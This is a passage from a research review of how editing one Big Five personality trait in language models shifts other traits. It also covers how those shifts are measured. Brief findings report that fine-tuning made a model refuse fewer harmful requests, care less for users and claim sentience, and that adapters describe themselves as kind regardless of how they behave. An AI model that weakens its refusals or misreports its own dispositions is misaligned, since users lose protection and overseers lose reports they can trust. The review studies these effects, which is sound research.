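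Blas and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. Of the four pairs they checked, conscientiousness and neuroticism matched the human pattern least often, in one of 13 models (Gemma 3 27B). But a pair fails their test if any of its four correlations has the wrong sign, so the dedicated Qwen adapters would fail it too. Three of the adapters' four shifts have the expected sign, but the adapter that lowered neuroticism also lowered conscientiousness, by 6%. The contrast in the table is still negative because the adapter that raised neuroticism lowered conscientiousness by more, 22%.

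Blas and colleagues also left out any score for which a straight-line fit against steering strength explained less than 75% of the variation. About 96% of target scores were kept, but only 56% of non-target scores were, so some models have no result for some pairs. The low rate for non-target scores also means that a side effect may change direction at a different steering strength.

Extraversion and agreeableness are the other pair with a consistent relationship across the three models, rising and falling together. Their facets also overlap, since extraversion includes friendliness and cheerfulness, which a reader could easily take for kindness.

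In Qwen, however, changing agreeableness reliably shifts extraversion in the same direction, but not the reverse. Raising agreeableness raised extraversion in all four versions, by 7% to 24%, and lowering it lowered extraversion by 5% to 20%. Raising extraversion increased agreeableness only with the dedicated adapter and slightly reduced it in the other three versions. One possible reason is that kind replies usually sound friendly, but extraversion also includes assertiveness and excitement-seeking, which can make an outgoing character pushy.

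### Neuroticism with agreeableness and extraversion

Steering linked agreeableness and neuroticism more symmetrically than any other pair. In Llama, editing either trait moved the other by 3.1 points in the opposite direction. Bhandari and colleagues published full matrices for five versions of their vectors, and in all five the neuroticism edit lowered agreeableness by 3.1 to 3.6 points. In two of them, that edit moved agreeableness more than neuroticism. In Ministral, editing agreeableness moved neuroticism by −2.3 points, but the neuroticism edit failed, so there is no good test of the reverse effect.

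The dedicated Qwen adapters show almost no inverse link between neuroticism and agreeableness. The adapter that raised neuroticism by 26% left agreeableness unchanged, and the one that lowered agreeableness by 36% barely changed neuroticism. Only raising agreeableness had the expected effect, lowering neuroticism by 19%.

The difference doesn't seem to come from Qwen itself. When the project merged adapters for single adjectives into edits for the same model, all four shifts had the expected signs:

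- raising neuroticism lowered agreeableness by 45%;
- lowering neuroticism raised agreeableness by 27%;
- raising agreeableness lowered neuroticism by 8%;
- lowering agreeableness raised neuroticism by 16%.

One possible explanation is that neuroticism covers anger as well as anxiety, depression and self-consciousness. An angry reply is disagreeable almost by definition, but an anxious one can be polite. If the dedicated adapter learned mostly worry and the merged edit learned more irritability, both would raise neuroticism but only the merged edit would lower agreeableness. Scoring anger and anxiety separately would test this.

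In Blas and colleagues' experiments, agreeableness and neuroticism had the expected opposite signs in nine of 13 models. Llama-3.1-8B was one of the four exceptions, although the closely related Llama-3-8B has a strong link in the table. The two results may differ less than they seem to, because a model fails the test if just one of four signs is wrong.

Extraversion and neuroticism also move in opposite directions in both steered models, as they do in people. In Qwen, the dedicated extraversion adapters moved the two traits in the same direction. Raising extraversion raised neuroticism by 12%, and lowering extraversion lowered neuroticism by 27%. In the other three versions, lowering extraversion raised neuroticism by 10% to 23%.

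Whether making a model less extraverted also makes it more neurotic may depend largely on how the training material describes an introvert. Extraversion includes cheerfulness, so an introvert could be described as gloomy, which counts as neurotic, but could also be described as quiet and composed. Blas and colleagues' baseline prompt for low extraversion describes someone who tends to be "passive and calm". A model that follows such a description closely should become less neurotic as it becomes less extraverted.

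### Openness with the other four traits

Openness and extraversion rise and fall together under steering. The contrasts are 3.0 and 1.9 points in Llama and 2.7 and 2.4 points in Ministral. The two traits overlap, since openness includes adventurousness and extraversion includes excitement-seeking.

In Qwen, the adapter that raises openness lowered extraversion by 7%, and the one that raises extraversion lowered openness by 28%. Both effects were negative in all four versions of the Qwen edits, although most of the falls were 11% or less. The project labels its openness factor "Intellect", which may explain part of the difference. A judge looking for interest in ideas could mark down a chatty answer that a judge looking for adventurousness would mark up.

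Blas and colleagues found that openness and extraversion moved together consistently in only four of 13 models. One of the four is Llama-3.1-8B, which agrees with the steering results in the table. Another is Qwen3-4B, which disagrees with the adapter results. Qwen3-4B is older than Qwen3.5-4B but similar in size and from the same family, so the negative link in the adapters is probably not a fixed property of Qwen models.

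The relationship between openness and conscientiousness depends on whether the comparison is with the unedited model or with the opposite edit. Under steering, conscientiousness was higher after raising openness than after lowering it, by 1.9 points in Llama and 2.3 in Ministral. In Qwen, the adapter that raised openness lowered conscientiousness by 35% from the unedited model's level, one of the two largest falls in the "raising only" column.

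But lowering openness also lowered Qwen's conscientiousness. The pattern holds for all four versions:

| Qwen edit | Conscientiousness when raising openness | Conscientiousness when lowering openness | High-minus-low contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated adapters | −35% | −13% | −1.0 |
| Merged edits | −8% | −42% | +1.6 |
| Adjective averages | −16% | −26% | +0.5 |
| Adjective averages with self-reflection | −22% | −30% | +0.4 |

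The contrast is positive in three of the four versions, as it is in Llama and Ministral, but Qwen never became more conscientious when openness rose. Its positive contrasts arose because conscientiousness fell further when openness fell than when it rose. The same could be true of the steered models, since contrasts of 1.9 and 2.3 points don't show that raising openness made them more conscientious than they were without steering.

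The reverse edit, lowering conscientiousness, had a more consistent effect. It lowered Qwen's openness in all four versions, by 19% to 49%. The project calls this joint fall a "competence bundle". A careless answer tends to be disorganized and to contain few ideas, so a judge may score it lower on both traits.

In people, openness is only weakly correlated with agreeableness and neuroticism, but steering links it strongly to both. Qwen shows little sign of either link. In all four versions, agreeableness fell and neuroticism rose whether the edit raised or lowered openness. Openness also fell after every edit to agreeableness or neuroticism. Shifts that don't depend on the direction of the edit may be drift, and they are weak evidence that the traits are linked.

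### Conscientiousness with extraversion and agreeableness

Conscientiousness and extraversion are the only pair of traits whose relationship differs in direction between the two steered models. Raising one tends to lower the other in Llama, whereas the two rise together in Ministral. This difference holds in all five published versions of the vectors, once the two Llama vectors reversed by the order-dependent subtraction are flipped back.

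| Effect across the five versions | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Editing conscientiousness, change in extraversion | −1.1 to −2.3 | +0.1 to +1.0 |
| Editing extraversion, change in conscientiousness | −0.4 to −1.8 | +1.5 to +2.1 |

This is the best evidence in the table that the models differ. Bhandari and colleagues used the same training texts, steering method, questions and judge for both models. The vectors could still act at different layers, because the method selects layers separately for each model.

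Either a positive or a negative link between conscientiousness and extraversion makes psychological sense. Conscientiousness includes cautiousness, which conflicts with an extravert's excitement-seeking, but also achievement-striving, which fits an extravert's high activity level. Conscientiousness may be linked more to caution in Llama and more to energy in Ministral. In people, the two traits have a mildly positive correlation of 0.29.

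In the Qwen adapters, whether conscientiousness and extraversion move together depends on which one is edited, so testing edits to only one of them would be misleading. Editing conscientiousness moved extraversion slightly in the same direction, mainly because lowering conscientiousness also lowered extraversion. When extraversion was edited, the relationship was negative overall, because conscientiousness fell 35% when extraversion was raised but only 9% when it was lowered.

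Conscientiousness and agreeableness have one of the three strongest correlations in people. They were also the most consistent pair in Blas and colleagues' study, with the expected signs in ten of 13 models. They rise together in both steered models, but the size of the effect is uncertain in Ministral, where editing agreeableness shifted conscientiousness by 0.4 to 1.9 points across the five versions of the vectors.

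Qwen again differs, because raising agreeableness lowered conscientiousness by 20% to 26% in all four versions. Unedited Qwen already scored high on conscientiousness, so it had much more room to fall than to rise. Still, if the two traits were linked as they are in humans, the score should have risen or stayed near its starting point. Anyone using these edits to make Qwen kinder should check whether it has also become less thorough.

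### When the two directions of a pair differ

A correlation between two traits is a single number, but an edit has a direction. Openness and neuroticism in Llama show how large the difference can be. Steering openness changed neuroticism by −3.00 points, whereas steering neuroticism changed openness by −1.38. The edits also differed slightly in how far they moved their own targets, so it is fairer to divide each side effect by the target effect:

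- editing openness: −3.00 / 2.90 = −1.03;
- editing neuroticism: −1.38 / 3.25 = −0.42.

Steering openness therefore moved neuroticism about one point in the opposite direction for each point that openness changed, but steering neuroticism moved openness less than half a point for each point that neuroticism changed. The first effect was at least twice as large as the second in all five versions of the vectors. Limited room on the scale can't explain the difference, because openness moved 2.90 points when Bhandari and colleagues steered it directly.

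The training texts might explain this asymmetry. People who avoid new things often say that new things worry them, but an anxious person can be as imaginative as anyone else. Low-openness texts would then contain a lot of anxiety, while high-neuroticism texts would contain little about openness. The prompts in Blas and colleagues' baseline are similarly uneven. The description of a person low in openness includes "timid", but the description of a neurotic person doesn't mention imagination, curiosity or the arts. The judge also seems to have rated answers to different questions for the two edits, which could account for some of the gap.

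Editing openness had the largest side effects in both steered models. On average, the other four traits moved 91% as much as openness did in Llama and 83% as much in Ministral. By comparison, the average side effect of editing extraversion in Llama was 50%. Leaving out the failed neuroticism edit, editing openness also moved each other trait more than editing that trait moved openness, relative to the change in the edited trait.

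In Qwen, extraversion had the largest side effects instead, at 43% of the target effect, while the other four traits ranged from 22% to 26%. For six of Qwen's ten trait pairs, the side effect has the opposite sign depending on which trait is edited, although several of the figures are small. This happens for none of the pairs in Llama or Ministral. Hunter and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they fine-tuned models on a wider set of traits, so the effect of editing one trait in a pair is a poor guide to the effect of editing the other, at least for trained adapters.

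### How the pairs compare with people

The human correlations in the first table come from *The General Factor of Personality* (van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker, 2010), a meta-analysis of 212 studies with 144,117 participants. A later meta-analysis, *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence* (van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues, 2017), reprints all ten. The figures include a correction for the unreliability of questionnaires and for samples that cover only part of the normal range of personalities. Without the correction, they are about 30% smaller. For example, the correlation between openness and extraversion falls from 0.43 to 0.31.

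The strength of a correlation also varies between groups of people and between questionnaires. For openness and conscientiousness, the meta-analysis gives a range of −0.06 to 0.46, which should contain the true correlation in 80% of settings. The range for openness and neuroticism also includes zero, while the other eight pairs keep the same sign throughout their ranges. Park, Wiernik and colleagues found that features of the questionnaire are among the main reasons published correlations differ, so the values in the human column are useful for comparison but shouldn't be treated as fixed targets.

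Psychologists have proposed a general factor of personality to explain the signs of these correlations. People who score high on it tend to be more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable than average, and less neurotic. In the 2010 meta-analysis, this factor sits above two broader groupings, stability and plasticity, which in turn sit above the Big Five. It typically accounts for 20% to 60% of the variation in the traits. Its supporters think it reflects social effectiveness, the ability to behave in ways other people value. Critics think it largely reflects how people fill in questionnaires, because someone who wants to look good will tend to choose the flattering answer on all five traits. Another explanation is that some facets belong to two traits. Enthusiasm, for example, is part of both extraversion and agreeableness, so the two traits would correlate even without a general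 factor.

The general factor may reflect social effectiveness or only a habit of giving flattering answers, and there is evidence for both. It predicts how supervisors rate people's job performance, which is hard to explain if it is only a habit of giving flattering answers. But it shrinks when researchers reword questionnaire items in more neutral terms. The 2017 meta-analysis found that the general factor had a correlation of 0.85 with emotional intelligence measured by questionnaire, but only 0.28 when people had to solve emotional problems. Van der Linden and colleagues take both results as support for social effectiveness. The large gap could also mean that the personality and emotional intelligence questionnaires share a bias towards flattering answers.

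Estimates of the general factor's strength depend heavily on the analysis. *The Overall Strength of the GFP* (2017) examined 21 datasets using omega hierarchical, which estimates how much of the variation in a combined score comes from the general factor. The values ranged from 0.33 to 0.76 with three intermediate factors between the Big Five and the general factor, and from 0.07 to 0.67 with two. For the data from the 2010 meta-analysis, the number of intermediate factors made little difference, with values of 0.52 and 0.47.

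The "broader social axis" that Bhandari and colleagues proposed for language models has the same signs as the general factor, but the amount of spillover differs from what the human correlations would predict. The ten human correlations have an average size of 0.31, so if traits vary by similar amounts, a person one point above average on one trait should be about 0.31 points above average on another. In the two steered models, non-target traits moved 69% as far as the target, more than twice the human figure. In Qwen they moved 28% as far, close to the human figure, but the directions matched the human signs only about half the time.

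Traits can also correlate strongly without steering vectors or adapters. *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing extraversion through conversation text produced much stronger correlations between traits than those found in people. For example, the correlation between openness and extraversion was 0.94, compared with 0.43 in people.

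Even where the signs agree, the strongest pairs in people aren't reliably the strongest in models. One test is to average each pair's two effects (each trait's edit on the other trait), reverse the sign for pairs with neuroticism so that positive always means the human direction, and correlate the results with the size of the human correlations. The correlation is 0.22 for Llama, −0.36 for Ministral without the failed edit, and 0.03 for Qwen. With only ten pairs, none of these differs clearly from zero. The plainest example is openness and neuroticism, which have the weakest correlation of any pair in people but one of the largest side effects in steered Llama.

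## Whether the movement is in the model, the measurement or the editing procedure

When researchers steered openness in Llama-3-8B, its neuroticism score also changed substantially. The model may really have become more anxious as it became less open, the LLM judge may have read dull answers as anxious ones, or the edit may have damaged the text in ways that have little to do with openness. These explanations can all be partly true, and each makes different predictions about the published scores.

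### Which answers the judge rated

The decimals in Bhandari and colleagues' matrices may show how the judge's scores were calculated. The judge gives whole-number ratings, so an average over ten answers moves in steps of 0.1, over nine in steps of about 0.11 and over eight in steps of 0.125. The BFI-44 has ten questions for openness, nine each for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and eight each for extraversion and neuroticism.

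If the researchers had scored neuroticism from the eight neuroticism questions, every entry in the neuroticism column would be a multiple of 1/8. But steering agreeableness in Llama changed neuroticism by −3.11, which is −28/9 rounded and not a multiple of 1/8. In the ten matrices that the paper prints, the fraction depends on the row, which is the trait the researchers steered. Entries are multiples of 1/10 for openness, 1/9 for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and 1/8 for extraversion and neuroticism. This holds for 247 of the 250 entries. The other three, all in Llama's conscientiousness rows, are multiples of 1/8, as they would be if one of the nine ratings were missing.

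The most likely explanation is that the researchers asked each steered model only the questions for the steered trait, and the judge rated those answers on all five traits. The paper doesn't describe how the questions were scored, so this is an inference from the arithmetic, but it is hard to think of another procedure that would produce this pattern.

If the inference is right, the −3.00 for openness and neuroticism describes how anxious Llama sounded when it talked about art, ideas and imagination, because nobody asked the openness-steered model how it copes with stress. An answer about art is also weak evidence of whether someone is organised, so the judge had to rate conscientiousness from tone and general impression. Because all five scores come from the same eight to ten answers, one strange answer can shift all five.

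The spillover could still be real. A model that sounds distressed when asked about paintings has changed in a way users would notice. But the matrices can't show whether the change extends to situations where the non-target trait matters most.

The same inference may help explain why the neuroticism edit failed in Ministral. The judge would have scored that edit from direct questions about worry and moodiness, and developers may have trained the model to answer such questions calmly. The judge would have scored the other edits' effects on neuroticism from questions about other subjects, where anxiety could show more easily. Llama's neuroticism edit worked on the same questions, though, so the two models must also differ in some way.

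### Whether a pleasant answer earns every good trait

A halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone influences the ratings of particular qualities, is a known problem with the Big Five. The blog post *when personality psychologists are high* (2019) describes how the psychologist Colin DeYoung compared several sources of ratings to separate personality from the effects of the rating method. The post presents the result as strong evidence that a general evaluative bias adds to the correlations between the five scales. Later researchers included a separate halo factor in their models of the ratings.

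An LLM judge could have the same bias. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that two dimensions, social warmth and intellectual competence, captured much of the variation in a language model's internal representations of traits across 385 trait scales. A judge that organises traits this way might read a warm answer as agreeable, outgoing and calm. But if the edited model, which is also a language model, organises traits the same way, an edit that makes it warmer would actually change several traits together. The finding therefore makes both halo and genuine coupling more plausible.

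The published matrices contain evidence that halo doesn't fully explain the movement. In one version of the Llama vectors, steering conscientiousness changed its score by three points but barely changed the scores for the other traits, except extraversion. A judge rating by general impression would also have given the careless answers lower scores for openness and agreeableness. The judge here, GPT-4o-mini, evidently distinguished between the traits, at least in these nine answers.

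Hunter and colleagues' scoring procedure is better protected against halo. Each of their 24 traits has its own test of at least 100 questions. The judge first decides whether an answer provides any evidence about the trait, and the researchers discard the answer if it doesn't. A typical non-target trait still moved about a quarter as far as the target. The researchers also had a second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, rescore 1,200 answers. Its rankings correlated at 0.92 with those of the original judge, and at 0.69 to 0.95 for individual traits.

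Agreement between two language models rules out many random errors but not a bias they share. *Persona Cartography* goes further by calibrating its judge against a human-validated panel. This makes the scores more meaningful to human readers but wouldn't necessarily remove the halo effect, since human raters show it too.

The judge's scores and the model's weights sometimes indicate different traits. *Factors and axes*, a page by the project that trained the Qwen adapters, reports that one direction in weight space has a cosine of 0.81 with extraversion, yet the judge scores text steered along it as showing agreeableness. The judge may be scoring liveliness as kindness, or the direction may change agreeableness more than its position suggests, as the steering vectors do. The project does not resolve the disagreement.

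### What models report about themselves

Questionnaires avoid the judge but have their own problems. The same project gave the BFI-44 to its 100 single-adjective adapters for Qwen3.5-4B and compared their answers with the judge's scores for their free text. The table uses figures from the *Behaviour* page of Personality in weight space, with one sign reversed so that a positive correlation means agreement for every trait.

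| Trait | Correlation between self-report and judge | Self-report, high-end adapters | Self-report, low-end adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | −0.15 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Neuroticism | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The last two columns run from 0 to 1. Adapters trained on adjectives like "unkind" scored slightly higher on self-reported agreeableness than adapters trained on adjectives like "kind", even though the judge's ratings of their answers differed clearly.

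One cause is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The unedited model gave an average rating of 4.64 out of 5 to the 28 forward-keyed statements and 2.88 to the 16 reverse-keyed ones. Someone with no preference either way would average 3 on both. This tendency distorts the five trait scores by different amounts because the BFI's balance of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items varies by trait. A respondent who strongly agrees with everything scores 4.2 on openness, where eight of the ten items are forward-keyed, but 3.5 on extraversion and neuroticism and 3.2 on conscientiousness and agreeableness. An edit that only made a model more inclined to agree could therefore raise several trait scores at once, including neuroticism. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a draft post by the same project, reports a correlation of 0.72 between an adapter's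 tendency to agree and its neuroticism score.

Agreeing with every statement can't explain the agreeableness scores, because it would produce scores near 0.6 and the actual scores are above 0.9. To score that high, a model must also reject statements such as "tends to find fault with others". This looks like socially desirable answering, in which respondents choose the answers that make them look good. If a model describes itself as kind regardless of how it behaves, the questionnaire will miss spillover onto agreeableness.

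A better questionnaire can reduce these problems. On the same adapters, the scenario-based TRAIT test distinguished the high end from the low end for all five traits, while the BFI did so for only two. *Persona Cartography* used TRAIT for five of its six models, which makes its results more trustworthy.

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, show that wording matters as well. Statements with the same meaning produced different neuroticism ratings from the same model, and a judge's rating of its open answers gave yet another value. They propose to read the trait from the model's activations instead:

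1. Prompt the model to show the trait, to avoid it and to answer neutrally, and average the activations for each prompt.
2. Have a judge score the first two sets of answers, giving s(high) and s(low).
3. Calculate c, the fraction of the way from the low activation to the high one at which the neutral activation lies.
4. Set the trait score to s(low) + c[s(high) − s(low)].

With invented scores of 90 and 10 and c = 0.6, the neutral model would score 58. Ma and colleagues report that the method's scores are much more stable than questionnaire scores. But the method would be a poor test of spillover from steering. A researcher could keep the unedited model's high and low activations as fixed reference points and measure how far an edit moved the model between them. At the steered layer, this measurement would show no spillover onto a trait whose vector was perpendicular to the steering vector,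 even if the edit changed the final text a lot.

Questionnaire bias can't explain the main results on either side of the dispute, because judges scored written answers from the Llama adapters, the steered models and the Qwen adapters.

### The adapter that was meant to change nothing

Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter the same way as their other ten, but with a description instructing the model not to vary on any of the five traits. It still changed Llama's behaviour. In one test, where a user wrongly objected to a correct answer, it changed how often the model apologised almost as much as the adapter for raising agreeableness did. A control adapter for Gemma 3 27B also affected how much frustration the model showed with impossible puzzles.

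The instruction not to vary may have affected the answers, or some other part of the training may be responsible. Baines and colleagues looked for the shared change in the weights and found a direction that separated the unedited model from all ten trait adapters. They shifted the adapters along this direction to try to make them cleaner, but the adapters then stopped expressing their traits. The control results show that the procedure has effects of its own, but they concern apologies and frustration, so they don't show how large those effects would be in a cross-trait matrix.

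In the Qwen adapters, raising extraversion lowered conscientiousness by 35% of the room left on the scale, and lowering extraversion also lowered it, by 9%. The fall in both cases suggests that part of the change is drift, because conscientiousness would have moved in opposite directions if it simply followed extraversion up or down.

*OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* shows the same thing for every edit that didn't target conscientiousness. The table converts the paper's percentages into points on the seven-point scale.

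| Edited trait | Change in the edited trait (raised / lowered) | Change in conscientiousness (raised / lowered) | High-minus-low contrast | Average of the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +1.0 / −1.1 | −1.6 / −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Extraversion | +1.8 / −0.7 | −1.6 / −0.4 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Agreeableness | +1.4 / −1.3 | −1.2 / −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Neuroticism | +0.9 / −0.2 | −1.0 / −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.6 |

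Conscientiousness fell under all eight edits aimed at other traits, by 0.9 points on average. Openness also fell under all eight edits aimed at other traits, by about 0.8 points. Under the extraversion edits, conscientiousness fell by 1.0 points on average. The contrast of −1.2 leaves out this fall, so on its own it suggests a simple trade-off between being outgoing and being careful.

Contrasts can also contain some drift. If stronger edits cause more drift, and the raising adapter is stronger than the lowering one, the difference in drift remains after subtraction. This could explain the extraversion and neuroticism rows, where the raising adapters moved their targets much further and conscientiousness fell further in about the same proportion. It doesn't explain the openness and agreeableness rows, where the two adapters were about equally strong. Conscientiousness fell more than twice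 as far there when the target was raised, so those two links seem to depend on the direction of the edit.

### Where drift comes from

Hunter and colleagues measured drift directly by training three copies of each model on answers written to express no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. The model showed less care for the user, refused fewer harmful requests and claimed more often to be sentient. The same three changes were three to five times as large when averaged over the edits aimed at other traits. Fine-tuning of any kind therefore accounts for some of the drift, and training a model to express any strong trait seems to add more.

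Much of the drift in Qwen3.5-9B was a return towards the base model. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant. This could partly be a statistical effect, since extreme scores tend to move towards the middle after any disturbance, but the correlation was still 0.72 after Hunter and colleagues took the starting scores into account. Editing any trait seems to undo some of the assistant's training.

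Drift may also come from a change in how the model speaks. The second stage of the Qwen project's character training, which the project skipped for the ten Big Five adapters, fine-tunes each model on its own reflections in character. *What the stage-two shared direction does* reports that all 134 adapters learned a common direction that makes the model speak as the character. Pushing Qwen along this direction made it stop offering lists of options for a message and start describing a sharp tug in its chest. At the strongest setting, about ten times the strength in a finished adapter, 46% of answers were in character, compared with none before the push. The average of the first-stage adapters had the same effect, though the common direction makes up a smaller part of each first-stage adapter.

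This could explain why conscientiousness and openness fall together. An assistant that gives organised lists of ideas will probably score high on both, and a character talking about its feelings may score lower even if nobody made it careless or incurious. The explanation is untested because *Personality in weight space* didn't have these answers judged on the Big Five.

The length limit on answers may add to the effect. *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both*, from Personality in weight space, reports that about 59% of answers in the project's corrected steering tests hit the limit and stopped mid-sentence. That limit was 512 tokens, and the tests of the ten Big Five adapters allowed only 200. The unedited model had the same limit, so the cutoff matters only if an edit makes answers longer or delays their main point.

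Drift is a weaker explanation for the steering results in Llama and Ministral. Those results are differences between steering in opposite directions, so any effect that is equal in both directions cancels out, yet spillover is still 69%.

### Ceilings and damaged text

Effects of unequal size in the two directions don't cancel, and they are likely when a score starts near the end of its scale. Unedited Qwen scores about 5.7 out of 7 on conscientiousness. Steering it along the project's "Competence" direction raised conscientiousness by only 0.7 points one way but lowered it by 3.5 the other.

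Ceilings don't explain every weak edit. Steering along another direction lowered emotional stability by 1.9 points but raised it by only 0.2, although it could have risen about 2.3 points before reaching the top of the scale.

High starting scores could create the appearance of a general social axis. Assistants usually begin agreeable, conscientious and calm, so an edit that damages the text can worsen these traits more than it can improve them. If lowering a trait does more damage than raising it, openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness will all score lower after the lowering edit, and neuroticism will score higher. The contrasts would then have the signs of a social axis even if the traits had no specific links to one another.

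The fluency scores for Llama partly fit this account. With perpendicular vectors, fluency was much lower after lowering openness than after raising it, and the openness edit had the largest side effects relative to the change in openness. For extraversion, fluency was nearly equal in the two directions, and the average side effect was smaller, though still half as large as the change in extraversion. Unequal damage may therefore have inflated the side effects of editing openness, but it can't easily explain those of editing extraversion.

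### Correlations inherited from the training text

An edit can also pass on associations from the text used to build it, whether that text comes from BIG5-CHAT or a teacher model.

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* tested how much the training text matters by training two further sets of 100 adapters on altered data. The first set used data with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in half of each trait's pairs, so that the examples no longer pointed consistently towards the trait. The relationships between adapters vanished, and a factor analysis found no factors. The second set kept each trait's examples intact but assigned them to the wrong trait name. The relationships returned, and they followed the examples instead of the names. The pattern of overlap between adapters therefore depends on what the training text contains.

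The training text may just be bringing out a pattern that the model already has. The project gave the unedited model each trait description as a prompt and recorded its activations. The traits were arranged in these activations much as they were in the adapters' weights. After the two arrangements were rotated and scaled to match, one explained 74% of the variation in the other, compared with 4% for shuffled data. This is good evidence that the overlap isn't just a by-product of training. But the same descriptions were used to generate the training text, so any associations in them would appear in both arrangements.

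A small difference in the teacher's instructions might explain why only the dedicated extraversion adapter made Qwen more agreeable. *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)* notes that the teacher couldn't use the trait's adjective when writing examples for the single-adjective adapters, but could use words such as "warm" or "curious" for the ten Big Five adapters. If the teacher's extraverts often called themselves warm, the extraversion adapter could have learned warmth as well.

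Hunter and colleagues still found spillover after carefully filtering their examples. They scored every example answer on all the study's other traits and had a model rewrite or replace questions that brought out more than one unintended trait. However, they acknowledge that the examples still carried cues about other traits.

### Spillover that remains

The link between conscientiousness and extraversion was negative in Llama and positive in Ministral, which makes it the hardest result to attribute to measurement or training text. A halo effect should have pushed the two traits in the same direction in both models, and an association in BIG5-CHAT should have biased both sets of vectors in the same way. Either the models represent these traits differently, or the vectors acted at different layers and reached different parts of the same representation.

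A link between agreeableness and low neuroticism also remains after adjusting for drift. Before their factor analysis, Hunter and colleagues subtracted the average spillover for each editing method, which removes changes common to all the edits. Agreeableness still loaded at 0.88 on one of the three shared factors, and neuroticism loaded at −0.43. Drift alone can't produce this link, but the result doesn't rule out halo or inherited associations, because the three models had the same judge and training examples.

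When the Qwen project mixed its five trait directions in ten different ways, the typical result differed from the sum of the separate effects by 53% of the predicted change, about two and a half times the noise in the judge's scores. The effects added up fairly well when the edits pushed behaviour the same way, but not when they opposed each other. A fixed amount of halo or drift wouldn't produce this difference between matching and opposing edits, which suggests that the traits interact inside the model in ways that single-trait edits don't reveal.
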